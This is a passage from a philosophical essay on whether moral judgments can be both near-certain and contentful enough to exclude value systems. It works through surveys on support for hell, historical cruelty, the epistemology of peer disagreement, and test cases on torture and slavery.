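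Clare Harris, who analysed the survey, answered that people who clicked at random would rarely meet all three conditions, and that the main results hardly changed when she included everyone who had failed the attention checks. She seems right about random clicking. Three of the seven points on the scale counted as agreement, "forever" was one of eleven options, and almost any position on the percentage slider was at least 1%, so a random clicker would qualify about 4% of the time, well below every figure in the table. But someone who always picked the most extreme answer would qualify every time, and so would someone who read "evil people" and wanted to express strong disapproval. Althaus and colleagues acknowledge that answers to abstract questions like these are unreliable, and that their online samples do not represent whole countries.

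Even if the percentages are accurate, they don't count against premise 3. Calling someone "evil" or "deserving" is already a moral judgment, so participants can agree to punish deserving people and still think that undeserved pain is always wrong. These participants do think some people deserve unbearable pain forever, so they reject the substantive judgment that nobody does. Whether anyone can be near-certain of that judgment is a separate question.

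Some respondents might simply like the thought of others suffering and call it justice. Support for creating hell correlated with scores on a sadism questionnaire that has no items about what people deserve, but the correlation was only 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Several items measuring fanaticism correlated with support at least as strongly, at 0.26 to 0.37. Some supporters may well be sadists, but sadism doesn't seem to explain most of the support.

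Torture for information has more supporters than hell has in Britain or America. In 2016, for its *People on War* survey, the International Committee of the Red Cross asked more than 17,000 people in sixteen countries whether one may torture a captured enemy fighter to obtain important military information. About 36% said yes, 48% said no, and the rest did not know or preferred not to answer. The question specifies a purpose, so someone who said yes could still consider purposeless torture an outrage. "It is wrong to torture a captured fighter for information" is a substantive judgment, but so many people disagree with it that it is not an obvious candidate for near-certainty.

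### Cruelty without an excuse

Some cruelty appears to have had no point. Primo Levi, an Italian chemist who survived Auschwitz, devoted a chapter of *The Drowned and the Saved* (1986) to what he called useless violence. He accepted that much violence has an aim, even an evil one, but thought the Nazis often inflicted pain for its own sake, or far more of it than their aims required. They packed people into trains for days without water or a latrine. New prisoners at Auschwitz got no spoon, and unless they could buy one with bread, they had to lap up their soup like dogs. After the liberation, survivors found thousands of spoons in the camp's stores.

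Levi then cites the journalist Gitta Sereny's interview with Franz Stangl, the former commandant of the Treblinka extermination camp. Sereny asked why there had been so much humiliation and cruelty if the Germans were going to kill the prisoners anyway. Stangl answered that it conditioned the men who had to do the killing and made it possible for them. Levi takes this to mean that the guards degraded their victims to feel less guilty about murdering them, and he calls this the only usefulness of useless violence.

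Stangl was serving a life sentence when Sereny interviewed him, and he may have wanted to make the camp sound more rational than it was. Individual guards tormented people because they liked it. But when Sereny asked Stangl to explain the cruelty, he said it had a purpose. So the best-known description of pointless cruelty does not identify anyone who thought such cruelty was acceptable.

The rich libertines in the Marquis de Sade's novels rape, torture and kill, and between crimes they lecture each other on why they are right to do so. They argue that nature destroys its own creatures all the time, that virtue is only local custom, and that a strong man's pleasure is reason enough for anything. They deny outright that it is wrong to torture people for pleasure. But they are fictional, and it is not clear that Sade himself agreed with them. Although he lured a beggar named Rose Keller to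 his house in 1768 and whipped her, he wrote to his wife from prison that he was a libertine but not a criminal or murderer. During the French Revolution he opposed the death penalty, and the authorities imprisoned him for being too moderate.

Ian Brady is a better example. He and Myra Hindley murdered five children and teenagers in and around Manchester between 1963 and 1965. Brady admired Sade, and in *The Gates of Janus* (2001), his book about serial killers, he treated morality as a convention that bolder people disregard. He may have been posing, or he may have rejected all moral judgments, as an error theorist does, rather than specifically the judgment that killing for pleasure is wrong. But he was very different from the gentle error theorist who hates cruelty. If he believed what he wrote, at least one real person did not accept that judgment.

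People who tormented animals provide many more examples. For centuries, English crowds enjoyed watching dogs attack a tethered bull. When Parliament considered banning this in 1800 and again in 1802, William Windham opposed the ban. One of his main arguments was that gentlemen who hunted for sport had no business taking away the amusements of the poor. Some defenders said that bull-baiting encouraged courage, but Windham, a respected former minister, thought that amusement counted in its favour. Parliament did not ban it until 1835. "It is wrong to torment an animal for entertainment" therefore has content, and many people today are extremely confident of it.

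Premise 3 is safe when the wording of the judgment already contains a verdict. Himmler, Edwards and the SS court all condemned cruelty that they considered unnecessary or undeserved. The bolder version is nearly true of "it is wrong to torture people for pleasure", which only a few people, such as Brady, deny. But it is doubtful as a claim about all near-certain judgments, because people don't always justify cruelty to victims who they think hardly matter. Windham did not claim that the bull deserved it, nor did Himmler claim this about the women digging his ditch. Judgments about whose suffering matters are therefore more likely than judgments about cruelty in general to be both certain and contentful.

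### Wanting to hurt and approving of it

People who enjoy cruelty are much more common than people who defend it. In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013), Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus looked for enjoyment of cruelty among ordinary students. In their first experiment, 71 participants chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs in a modified coffee grinder, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring pain from ice water. The bugs had names, such as Muffin, and the machine made a convincing crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept them safe. Just over a quarter of participants chose to kill the bugs themselves, and they tended to have higher sadism scores than the others.

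In the second experiment, participants could blast an opponent with loud noise, knowing that the opponent would not retaliate. Many did so when it took no extra work. But only those with high sadism scores were willing to work through a boring task first to hurt an innocent person.

These experiments measured what people would do and how much they enjoyed it, not whether they thought it was right. A student who likes crunching bugs may be ashamed of liking it. A *desire to hurt* is an attraction to someone's suffering, whereas a value system that approves of hurting includes a belief that the suffering is good, right or at least permissible. Many people have one without the other. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* (2017) with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to carry it out. Himmler, if we believe him, approved of mass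 murder but found it a burden.

An exclusion criterion based only on beliefs can give perverse results. A test that barred everyone who believes in slavery would bar Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck is convinced that this is wrong, because he sees Jim as someone else's property. Bennett points out that all of Huck's principles and arguments favour turning Jim in, while his sympathy for Jim gives him no argument. Huck acts on his sympathy anyway, and thinks himself weak and wicked for it.

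One argument for extending the criterion to desires is that a person's desires can matter more to other people than his doctrines do. The author's comment under *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, a post about which human values might spoil the future, compares two possible trading partners for an altruist. A purely selfish person might agree to use a slightly less efficient technology that causes much less suffering, in return for some of the altruist's resources. A person who wants suffering for its own sake is much harder to satisfy, and it makes little difference to the victims whether he has a theory about it. A test for cruel desires would also avoid the triviality objection, because real people would fail it.

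A test that excluded people for wanting to torture would be hard to justify, though. Someone can be certain that torturing people for pleasure is wrong without being certain that a person who has merely wanted to do it should lose all say in the future. Sapolsky might fail the test because of his fantasy. The same post notes that some people with malevolent traits dislike their urges and would get rid of them if they could. They need treatment more than exclusion, and in the meantime a rule against torture would restrain them as well as it restrains anyone. There is also no reliable way to identify people with these traits. Althaus and colleagues think that existing measures are almost useless for screening powerful people, and that designing tests nobody can cheat would take a very long time.

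A narrower criterion could cover only desires that a person endorses. *Two sources of human misalignment* reports that some malevolent people approve of their own urges on reflection and regard empathy as weakness, although its author does not know how many. The narrower criterion could again apply to the person who agrees that recreational slaughter is morally wrong but sees no reason to be guided by morality. If he has thought about it and concluded that his pleasure is worth another person's agony, he has a view about what is good, and therefore a value system in the sense used here. The criterion can exclude him without excluding everyone who has ever had a cruel fantasy.

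Such a person would have strong reason to hide his view, and he could easily do so by professing other people's doctrines. Althaus and colleagues observe that an ideology can let people satisfy sadistic preferences and still think of themselves as virtuous. A sadist could work for the official who tortures dissenters, learn to say that the dissenters deserve it, and pass the test as his employer does.

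## Whether near-certainty survives real disagreement

Real people, such as Windham and Himmler, have denied some judgments whose wording contains no verdict. The objector can still argue that such judgments are never near-certain, perhaps because the laws of probability prevent a judgment from being both near-certain and contentful, or because learning that real people deny a judgment should make everyone else less sure of it.

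### What probability allows

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, pointed out that a claim becomes less probable as it rules out more. "It will rain on Friday" rules out a dry Friday. "It will rain on Friday and Saturday" also rules out a dry Saturday, so it is more informative, but it can't be more probable because it has more ways of being false. "Either it will rain on Friday or it won't" rules out nothing and has a probability of 1. Popper concluded that scientists who want informative theories should not look for probable ones.

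Someone designing an exclusion criterion wants judgments that are nearly certain and rule out a lot. Popper pointed out that a claim can't become more probable by ruling out more. This explains why broadening a judgment kept making it less certain in the disputes about killing and torture. "Never intentionally kill an innocent person" implies "never kill an innocent person for amusement", so nobody can consistently be more confident of the first than of the second. But Popper's point doesn't settle how much confidence the broader judgment loses, which depends on how probable the extra possibilities it rules out were. A judgment can rule out a great deal and remain very probable if everything it rules out was already very unlikely.

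We can make this exact. Let *p* be a person's credence in a moral judgment J. Suppose that several value systems deny J, and that at most one of them can be wholly correct. If any of them is correct, J is false, so her credence that one or another of them is correct can't exceed her credence that J is false, which is 1 − *p*. Since no two of them can be correct together, her credence that one or another is correct is the sum of her credences in each. Therefore:

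P(V₁) + P(V₂) + … + P(Vₙ) ≤ 1 − *p*

The sum may be much smaller than 1 − *p*, because J could be false for a reason not found in any existing value system. "Correct" here means entirely correct, so a system that is wrong about J may still be right about many other things. The inequality does not limit her credence in a revised version that includes J.

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.999 that it is wrong to kill a servant for disobedience, while a tenth of the world's people, more than 800 million, believe that the head of a household may do exactly that. They accept her description of the act but deny her judgment, so the judgment is contentful and would exclude their doctrine. The inequality requires only that she give the doctrine at most a one in a thousand chance of being correct. If its followers split into five sects with incompatible doctrines, her credences in the five can total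 at most 0.001, an average of 0.0002 each.

She may find this easy to accept, since how many people believe a claim is different from how probable it is. In a 2012 survey for the US National Science Foundation, about a quarter of Americans said that the sun goes around the earth, but that is no reason for an astronomer to give that view a credence of 0.25. A judgment's near-certainty therefore does not by itself make it trivial.

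It does require her to be consistent. She can't claim to be 99.9% sure that killing the servant is wrong and also concede, out of modesty, that the doctrine permitting it has perhaps a 5% chance of being right. If she gives utilitarianism a 2% chance, she can't be more than 98% sure of any judgment it denies, so none of her near-certain judgments can exclude utilitarians.

### Counting the dissenters

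The objector can reply that a credence of 0.999 may be consistent but is not reasonable for someone who knows about the 800 million. This gives the designer of a criterion a dilemma, because her judgment excludes nobody if nobody denies it, but if many people deny it, their dissent may be evidence that she is wrong.

The crudest way to account for dissent is to average everyone's credences. Suppose nine-tenths of people have a credence of 0.999 in her judgment and the other tenth have a credence of 0.001. The average is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001, or about 0.9. If she adopted that average as her own credence, she could bar the doctrine only by accepting a one-in-ten chance of a permanent mistake. A minority of that size is plausible, since similar or larger shares of people in several countries told Althaus and colleagues that we should create a hell.

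Even averaging people's credences would not fully vindicate the objection. Suppose everyone who accepts the judgment has a credence of 1 and everyone who denies it has a credence of 0. The average is then at least 0.999 as long as no more than one person in a thousand denies the judgment, or about eight million people worldwide. A designer who averaged could therefore still exclude the values of a sect of a few million.

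But averaging gives more weight to doctrines with more followers, which is a strange way to measure evidence. If the sect's members had unusually large families, the judgment against them would become less certain over a few generations, even if nobody discovered a new argument. And a person who averaged opinions in most ancient societies would have become very confident that slavery was permissible.

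Sidgwick had a better account of when dissent matters. He listed four requirements that a seemingly self-evident proposition must meet to have the highest certainty people can attain. Its terms must be clear and precise, careful reflection must confirm that it is self-evident, it must be consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident, and other people must not disagree about it. He defended the last requirement by observing that the truth is the same for everyone, so if two people's judgments conflict, at least one of them is wrong. If one of them has no more reason to suspect the other of error than to suspect herself, comparing the two judgments temporarily puts her in "a state of neutrality". She may alternate between affirming the proposition when she thinks about it and doubting it when she remembers the other person's judgment. Sidgwick says this isn't quite the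 same as suspending judgment, but he thinks it is very different from certainty.

Sidgwick found that ordinary moral maxims are seldom both precise and widely accepted. Almost everyone accepts them while they are vague, but the agreement disappears when somebody tries to make them definite. This is close to the dilemma about exclusion, though Sidgwick was generalizing about the maxims of common sense and did not claim that no precise judgment could ever keep its support.

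He also did not require literal unanimity. He was willing to call assent universal when any dissent would be "eccentric and paradoxical", and he asked each reader to consult the people "on whose moral judgment he is prepared to rely". A criterion based on this standard could exclude a few eccentrics, but it would also let a reader who relies only on people like himself find a consensus for almost anything.

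### When the other side are equals

Epistemologists have since developed Sidgwick's point about having no more reason to suspect the other person than oneself. Two people are *epistemic peers* on a question if, roughly, they are equally likely to judge it correctly. *Conciliationists* think that people should become less confident when they learn that a peer disagrees. In David Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic each calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Most people agree that the first friend should become about as confident in $45 as in $43.

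Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006) defends a strong version that he calls the equal weight view. Suppose two friends consider each other equally good at judging horse races, and after watching a race, each is confident that a different horse won. If the first friend could reasonably stay 70% confident that she was right, then after a hundred such disagreements she should expect to have been right in about seventy and her friend in about thirty. She would then have strong evidence that she was the better judge, without ever learning who won a race. Elga thinks this would be absurd even if she really were the better judge.

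Elga accepts that if 99 people one considers peers have independently reached the opposite answer, their agreement should swamp one's own opinion, because independent errors are unlikely to coincide. Giving peers equal weight therefore differs from averaging their opinions. Suppose ten people each have a 60% chance of judging a yes-or-no question correctly, their errors are independent, and the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If they split nine to one, the majority has about a 96% chance of being right. If a hundred such people split ninety to ten, the majority is almost certainly right. So if everyone had thought about the servant independently, a nine-to-one majority could support a credence far above 0.9.

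People don't form moral opinions independently, though. The 800 million may have learned their doctrine from the same few books and teachers, and much of the majority may have learned its view similarly. If we counted independent sources instead of people, the vote might be closer to three against two.

Thomas Kelly rejects equal weight. As Elga describes his view, what each person may reasonably believe typically depends on who has assessed the evidence correctly. If the woman has recognised a decisive reason not to kill the servant, and the doctrine's followers have missed it, she can reasonably remain near-certain while they ought to change their minds. On this *steadfast* view, a person can remain certain however many mistaken people disagree. The view may well be right about who is being reasonable. But the followers will also apply it to themselves, and someone writing an exclusion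 criterion cannot look up which side has assessed the reasons correctly.

Elga also lets people stand firm in some disagreements. If the woman's share of a modest dinner comes to $28 and her friend tells her it is $280, she should think her friend has made the mistake. Even before doing the sum, she would have expected any answer that struck her as insane to be wrong. The same reasoning may apply to the idea of killing a servant for disobedience, if that also strikes her as insane.

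The doctrine's followers may feel the same about a household in which servants can disobey. Elga considers this kind of symmetry and concludes that neither friend should favour her own answer if each finds the other's insane and each has been wrong in about half of their past disputes like this. Friends can learn their record by checking the bill with a calculator, but moral opponents have no such check, so the woman doesn't know how often the views she finds insane turn out to be right.

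### Whether deep opponents are equals

Elga denies that the equal weight view requires people to suspend judgment about nearly everything controversial, because not every intelligent dissenter is a peer. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are important in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions. So even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects that if they disagree about it, Beth will probably be mistaken. Ann can therefore deny that Beth is her peer on this question while still thinking her clever, honest and well informed.

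The woman can treat the followers of the household doctrine the same way. They presumably also think that a master owns the people under his roof, that obedience is the highest virtue, and that a servant's life matters less than the order of the house. If she thinks they are wrong about all this, they are not her peers on the punishment of servants, and it hardly matters how many there are. Elga even thinks that if somebody has been wrong often enough about related questions, learning that he disagrees should make us more confident.

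The obvious objection is that this is circular. Ann discounts Beth's opinion because she thinks Beth is wrong about souls and rights, but the two also disagree about those questions. Ann should therefore treat all these disagreements as one and ask how likely Beth is to be right overall.

Elga replies that this question has no answer. A person can say what she thinks of Jennifer Lopez after setting aside what she has read in the tabloids, but not after setting aside her beliefs that humans have bodies and that the earth exists, because too much of her thinking depends on those beliefs. If Ann sets aside everything she believes about the cluster, she loses much of her ethical and political outlook, including her opinions about what makes someone good at ethics. She then has no definite opinion of Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view doesn't require any particular response from her,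 including suspending judgment.

This is a good reply to the charge that conciliationism makes people spineless, but it helps much less if someone wants to exclude people permanently. It shows that one argument for lowering her confidence fails, but it does not show that her confidence was justified, and her opponents can use the same reply to keep theirs. The official who tortures dissenters could say that his prisoner is also wrong about God, damnation and the authority of the Church, so he can disregard the prisoner's opinion about torture.

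On Elga's view, a person must take dissent seriously when the dissenter shares most of her outlook, but may ignore it when he shares almost none. Steinhoff's defence of torture in rare emergencies should then worry a typical reader more than the official's defence of torture for heresy, which seems right. But the reply also has the odd implication that the more alien a value system is, the more easily a designer can remain certain that it is wrong. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that the correct moral view would probably strike most people as alien, she could dismiss the correct view in the same way. Horn (2014) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Elga's in *Three Challenges to Moral Realism*, where he considers fundamental disagreements the most serious threat to justified beliefs about objective moral truths.

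Real disagreement is a practical problem for popular moral beliefs as well as strange ones. Sherman points out in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that a great many people around the world deny that women should be treated as equals with men. An egalitarian will also disagree with many of them about marriage, authority and scripture, so each side can decline to count the other as peers. Sherman discusses the view that people in our circumstances should regard others as their moral peers. Someone who accepts this view can still believe that some people are worse judges of morality than others, because the view is about whether we can tell who they are.

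There may be ways to tell that don't depend on the disputed question. Most people accept that people are poor judges in their own case, so they should be suspicious if the followers of the household doctrine are mainly masters. They should also be suspicious if the masters have never listened to a servant, if the doctrine relies on a false claim about what servants can feel, or if anyone who doubts it is beaten. Such evidence could make the doctrine less credible even to people who have no opinion about servants. The same tests apply to the designer, who is also a judge in her own case because she may gain resources by excluding a rival.

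Even if the woman is inclined to ignore her opponents, she has to allow that conciliationism might be true. Its defenders have to apply it to their own belief in it. Christensen told 3:16 AM that he is significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, and joked that he is probably still more confident than it permits. Suppose the woman gives 10% credence to a theory on which her credence about the servant should be 0.9, and 90% to one on which it should be 0.999. If she averages them with those weights, she gets about 0.989, which raises her chance of being wrong from one in a thousand to more than one in a hundred. A small doubt about how to respond to disagreement could therefore end her near-certainty, though philosophers disagree about whether uncertainty over what one ought to believe should carry over in this way.

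### Being surer than any argument

One way to resist a challenge to a near-certain judgment is to start with the judgment. In 1939 G. E. Moore offered to prove that there is an external world by holding up his hands and saying "Here is one hand" and "here is another". A sceptic may argue that nobody can know this, but Moore thought he was more certain that he had hands than that all the sceptic's premises were true.

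*If Killing Isn't Wrong, Then Nothing Is* (Pleasants 2015) describes how Renford Bambrough used the same strategy in ethics in a 1979 book. Bambrough replaced the hand with a child who is about to have painful surgery. He thinks we know for certain that the child should have an anaesthetic.

Moore's strategy applies the same inequality to premises instead of value systems. If some premises together imply that J is false, one's credence that they are all true can't exceed 1 − *p*. For example, Edwards's argument for damnation implies that a child who offends God by telling a lie deserves eternal agony. Someone who is 99.9% sure that no child deserves this must give at most a 0.1% chance that Edwards's premises are all true, even if each sounds plausible and she can't say which is false.

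Moorean certainty can survive disagreement because it never depended on agreement. A person might be more confident that the child needs an anaesthetic than that any theory about epistemic peers is correct. If such a theory implied that she should give up her confidence, she would doubt the theory instead. Judgments of this kind are the best candidates so far for being both near-certain and contentful.

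But the inequality doesn't determine which belief to revise. Edwards could have been more certain of God's justice than of a critic's feelings about the child, and could have concluded that the critic's pity had misled her. Sidgwick warned that strong feelings and familiar opinions can both look like self-evident truths. He observed that people often see the rules of etiquette and honour as clearly as they see what is right, although custom usually decides those rules. A duellist in 1800 might have been as sure that he must answer an insult as Bambrough was about the anaesthetic.

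A person can therefore use Moore's strategy legitimately and still need to check whether her certainty comes from the kind of source that produces false certainties. In the anaesthetic case, the check would probably reassure her, because the child's pain is an obvious reason that people can see without learning a code of manners.

It is harder to find anybody who denies Bambrough's judgment. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthetic, but many of them doubted that newborns felt pain as older patients do, or thought the drugs were too dangerous. They could still agree that a child facing painful surgery should have an anaesthetic if it is safe. The disagreement ended largely because researchers produced better evidence about pain and drugs.

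### Certainty that nobody states

Ludwig Wittgenstein accepted Moore's examples but rejected his account of them. In the notes published as *On Certainty*, he argued that claiming to know something makes sense only where one could give grounds for it or doubt it. People don't have grounds for believing that they have hands, because nothing they could cite as evidence is more certain. Such things "stand fast" for them, like the hinges on which a door turns, and make it possible to doubt and investigate everything else.

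Pleasants extends this to morality. He thinks it is a *basic moral certainty* that killing an innocent and non-threatening person is very wrong, "absent special excusing or justifying circumstances". He asks us to imagine someone announcing in ordinary conversation that it is wrong to kill people. Listeners would wonder why the speaker had said it. Philosophers have tried to explain what makes killing wrong, for example by suggesting that it causes "universal and irreversible disability". Pleasants reports that audiences usually laugh when he reads these explanations to them. He thinks the explanations are true but absurd, because the wrongness of killing needs no grounds.

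A certainty of this kind must be one that nobody seriously doubts. Critics have therefore looked for people who doubt it, and Pleasants and his defenders have explained each case away. Stefan Rummens objects that murderers break the norm against killing, whereas nobody who jumps out of a window can break the rule that humans can't fly. Pleasants reasonably answers that a murderer can be certain that killing is wrong and do it anyway. But Rummens also cites the Nazis, and Robert Brice argues that societies differ on who counts as innocent, or as a person.

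Pleasants replies that the Germans under Hitler never lost the certainty, but stopped applying it to groups they had come to see as dangerous and not really persons. Similarly, people in slave-owning societies could see that slaves suffered badly, but thought that slavery was natural and that slaves were suited to nothing better. He thinks every society has the certainty but makes different exceptions to it. He cites Himmler's horrified physical reaction to a mass killing as evidence that the certainty is basic. An exclusion criterion based on it would therefore not exclude Himmler or any society that Pleasants discusses.

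Something similar happened in a debate about children born into the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla army. According to *Certainties and the Bedrock of Moral Reasoning*, an article by Deininger and Grimm, José María Ariso argues that these children were brought up to fight without any concept of moral right and wrong, so the certainty can't be universal. Samuel Laves replies that the children shared the certainty, because they distinguished enemies, whom they considered guilty, from other people. Enrico Galli argues that the children either had the certainty and violated it, or lacked it and did not share our form of life. On Galli's account, it is hard to see how anyone within our form of life could count as denying the certainty.

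Fairhurst (2019), in *Problems in Pleasants' Wittgensteinian Idea of Basic Moral Certainties*, objects that having so many exceptions is a problem for a certainty, and describes two cases of euthanasia in which he thinks people can meaningfully doubt it. In *Why Natural Moral Certainties Exist*, Laves defends Pleasants and describes these certainties as ones that no reasonable moral agent can doubt. If doubting them is enough to make a person unreasonable, this description again guarantees that no reasonable person denies them.

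Premise 2 also applies here, because the qualification "absent special excusing or justifying circumstances" contains a verdict. Deininger and Grimm point out that on one reading Pleasants's certainty amounts to the "wrongness of (wrongful) killing", which is circular. Without the qualification, people can doubt the judgment, and they do when they discuss mercy killing.

Deininger and Grimm conclude that no moral proposition with content is beyond doubt in Wittgenstein's strictest sense. They think only rules of thought, such as "equals are to be treated equally", meet that standard. If a parent cutting a birthday cake gives one child a bigger slice, the others will protest, and the parent will have to cite some difference, perhaps that it is that child's birthday. The rule is certain because it leaves open which differences matter. A slave-owner can accept it and claim that slaves are not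 his equals, and Peter Singer can use it to argue that a dog's interest in avoiding pain counts as much as a similar human interest.

But they set a very high standard for certainty, which a judgment meets only if denying it is unintelligible, like denying that 7 + 5 = 12. They disagree with the philosopher Cora Diamond, who thinks that "slavery is unjust and insupportable" meets it. They argue that the Americans who defended slavery in the 1830s were wrong but still intelligible. An exclusion criterion doesn't need certainty this strong. A reader can understand every step of a slave-owner's argument and still give its conclusion less than one chance in ten thousand of being true.

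## Candidate judgments tested for certainty and content

To escape the triviality objection, a judgment has to be near-certain and also contradict something that real people believe. Three tests help in looking for one:

1. *The wording test.* The judgment contains no moralised term, so its certainty can't come from a verdict hidden in its words.
2. *The denial test.* A named doctrine with living adherents denies it. This is stricter than the definition of a contentful judgment, which asks only for a value system that real people hold. But a doctrine usually has texts that anyone can check, while a lone sadist may be posing and a survey respondent may have misread the question.
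3. *The hard-case test.* The judgment withstands its strongest counterexample without a new qualifier, such as "unless it saves lives".

These tests don't measure credence, since someone could find no counterexample to a judgment and still be only 99% sure of it. But if she thinks it may well be false in some possible case, she can't be near-certain of it as worded.

### Torture as entertainment

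"Torturing someone only to amuse onlookers is wrong" passes the wording test, because we can replace "torturing someone" with "inflicting extreme suffering on a defenceless person who has not agreed to it".

The ancient Romans went to the arena to watch people die, but this doesn't clearly show that they thought torture for entertainment was acceptable. When Seneca complained to a friend about the lunchtime executions, he imagined a spectator answering that the victim deserved it because he was a robber who had killed a man. No well-known religion or political movement today recommends torture as entertainment.

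Hedonistic act utilitarianism, a respectable philosophical theory, does permit it in principle, since it holds that the right act is whichever produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The entry on torture in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a standard objection, that such a theory would justify torturing a few innocent people if it gave intense pleasure to a much larger number of sadists. If an hour of torture is as bad as a billion hours of amusement are good, an hour-long broadcast to two billion delighted viewers would do more good than harm, and it would be right unless another act would do even better. Bagaric and Clarke, who defend torture on utilitarian grounds, insist that interrogators should torture only the guilty, and only for information. According to the entry, it is doubtful whether their theory can justify this restriction.

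So some people today deny the judgment, but nobody has much reason to fear them. In practice a utilitarian can nearly always find a harmless show to please the crowd instead, and many utilitarians work hard to reduce suffering. Most other people would call the broadcast wrong however many viewers it had. To be near-certain of this, they must give hedonistic utilitarianism almost no chance of being correct. They could avoid that by limiting the judgment to cases where a harmless show would please the crowd as much, but then the utilitarians would agree with them.

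### Torture in an emergency

"Torture is always wrong" also passes the wording test, and many people deny it. The difficulty is the hard case philosophers call the ticking bomb.

Michael Walzer published an early version of the ticking-bomb case in 1973. A political leader has to decide whether to torture a captured rebel who probably knows where some bombs, set to explode within a day, are hidden in apartment buildings. The leader gives the order, although he believes that torture is always wrong. Later writers replaced the bombs with a single nuclear bomb and stipulated that the prisoner planted it and that only torture will make him talk in time.

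There are real cases on a smaller scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes one from a former police officer in New South Wales. A thief drove off in a car with a three-year-old asleep on the back seat, then abandoned it in extreme heat. When the police caught him, he denied everything. They beat him until he told them where the car was, and they found the child alive but dehydrated and too weak to cry.

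McMahan, in *Torture and Method in Moral Philosophy*, argues that the ticking bomb case shows that most people don't believe in an absolute ban on torture, but that the thousands of potential victims mislead them about why torture could be justified. He imagines a captured terrorist who has ordered his followers to torture one innocent person at a secret location. McMahan thinks it could be permissible to torture the terrorist until he reveals the location, even if he had to suffer more than his victim otherwise would. If so, the justification is that the terrorist is *liable* to torture, not that torturing him is the lesser evil. Being liable means that torturing him would not wrong him, because it is his own fault that somebody has to suffer. Steinhoff's argument from self-defence is similar. As Fried explains it, Steinhoff thinks a kidnapper is still attacking a hidden child as long as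 he refuses to say where the child is.

David Sussman has tried to explain why torture might be worse than killing by arguing that it turns a person's will against itself and makes him an accomplice in his own violation. This could support the view that nobody can ever be liable to torture. In *Torture in Principle and in Practice*, McMahan replies with the example of a device that causes agonising pain from a distance. If a man is about to kill a child, a bystander could use the device to leave him writhing on the ground while the child escapes. Using the device doesn't turn the man's will against itself, and it seems better than shooting him.

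Some defenders of a ban object to the examples instead. Michael Davis calls torture absolutely wrong "for all practical purposes", because he thinks no emergency has ever justified it or ever will. The child in the hot car is an awkward case for him. Albie Sachs, whom the South African security forces tortured under apartheid, considered it horrific to discuss torture through invented situations. He preferred to describe what had happened to him. His account is very moving, but McMahan thinks its force depends on Sachs's innocence and his torturers' aims. He asks readers to imagine the same treatment being used on an apartheid jailer to make him reveal where he keeps the keys to cells in which other people are being tortured.

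An absolutist must also say where torture begins. If twisting someone's arm counts, the ban is implausible. If the threshold is much higher, she has to explain why pain just above it can never be justified when pain just below it sometimes can.

The best argument for a ban without exceptions concerns laws and institutions. Fried, who began as an absolutist, concedes that torture may have been justified when German police beat a kidnapper and so rescued a child from a buried box. But he points out that in wartime hundreds or thousands of captured officers and officials may know about coming attacks, so a rule with an exception for such knowledge would permit torture on a huge scale. McMahan also wants the law to prohibit torture without exception, because the officials who consider using it are judges in their own case. A person can accept this and still think that the police who beat the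 car thief did nothing wrong, so "torture is always wrong" fails the hard-case test. As a criterion, it would also exclude McMahan's views, even though he wants every country to ban torture.

One can make the judgment more certain by adding exceptions:

- "Torture is wrong unless the victim is responsible for a threat that only torturing him can stop." Steinhoff could probably accept this as a general rule. McMahan still denies it, because he thinks that most people would, rightly, torture one innocent person for a year to spare a billion others the same.
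- "... or unless it prevents vastly greater suffering." McMahan can now agree. The official who tortures dissenters may still disagree, if he tortures them only because he thinks that they have earned it.
- "... or unless the victim deserves it." The official agrees too.

Each exception removes a reason to doubt the judgment and leaves fewer people who deny it. The last exception also brings back a moralised term, "deserves".

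### Owning people as property

The judgment about slavery that "owning people as property is wrong" is a better candidate. It passes the wording test because ownership is a legal relation that one can describe without approving or disapproving of it.

Millions of people would have denied that slavery is wrong in 1850, when there were more than three million slaves in the United States alone and slavery was also legal in Brazil and Cuba. Its defenders weren't hesitant. In a sermon in Charleston that year, James Henley Thornwell, a leading Presbyterian minister, described the opponents of slavery as atheists, socialists and Jacobins, and its supporters as the friends of order and regulated freedom. An exclusion criterion designed by his congregation might well have barred the abolitionists.

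Thornwell also shows how easily a defender of slavery can agree with the judgment that owning people is wrong. He dismissed "property of man in man" as a fiction because he thought that a master owned only a right to the slave's labour. He could therefore have accepted the judgment and kept his slaves. A judgment that describes what masters did, which was to buy and sell people and force them to work, is safer.

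By 1981, when Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery, hardly anyone still defended it in public. Then in October 2014 Islamic State, the jihadist group that had seized much of Iraq and Syria, published an article in its magazine *Dabiq* defending its enslavement of Yazidis, a religious minority in northern Iraq. The group claimed that the Yazidis were polytheists, so Islamic law allowed Muslims to enslave their women and children. It said it had taken a fifth of the captives and divided the rest among the fighters who had taken part in the attack, and that any Muslim who denied or mocked the practice would be abandoning Islam. In a pamphlet issued soon afterwards, it permitted owners to buy, sell and give away female captives because they were "merely property". More than a hundred Muslim scholars had already signed an open letter telling the group's leader that Islam forbids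 the reintroduction of slavery.

The group lost its territory, but it still has followers, so the judgment passes the denial test. The group's defence of slavery is unusually direct. Himmler said that the Jews were trying to destroy Germany, and Edwards said that the damned had offended God. The *Dabiq* article justified enslaving Yazidi children by their people's religion, without needing to claim that any particular child was dangerous or had done anything wrong.

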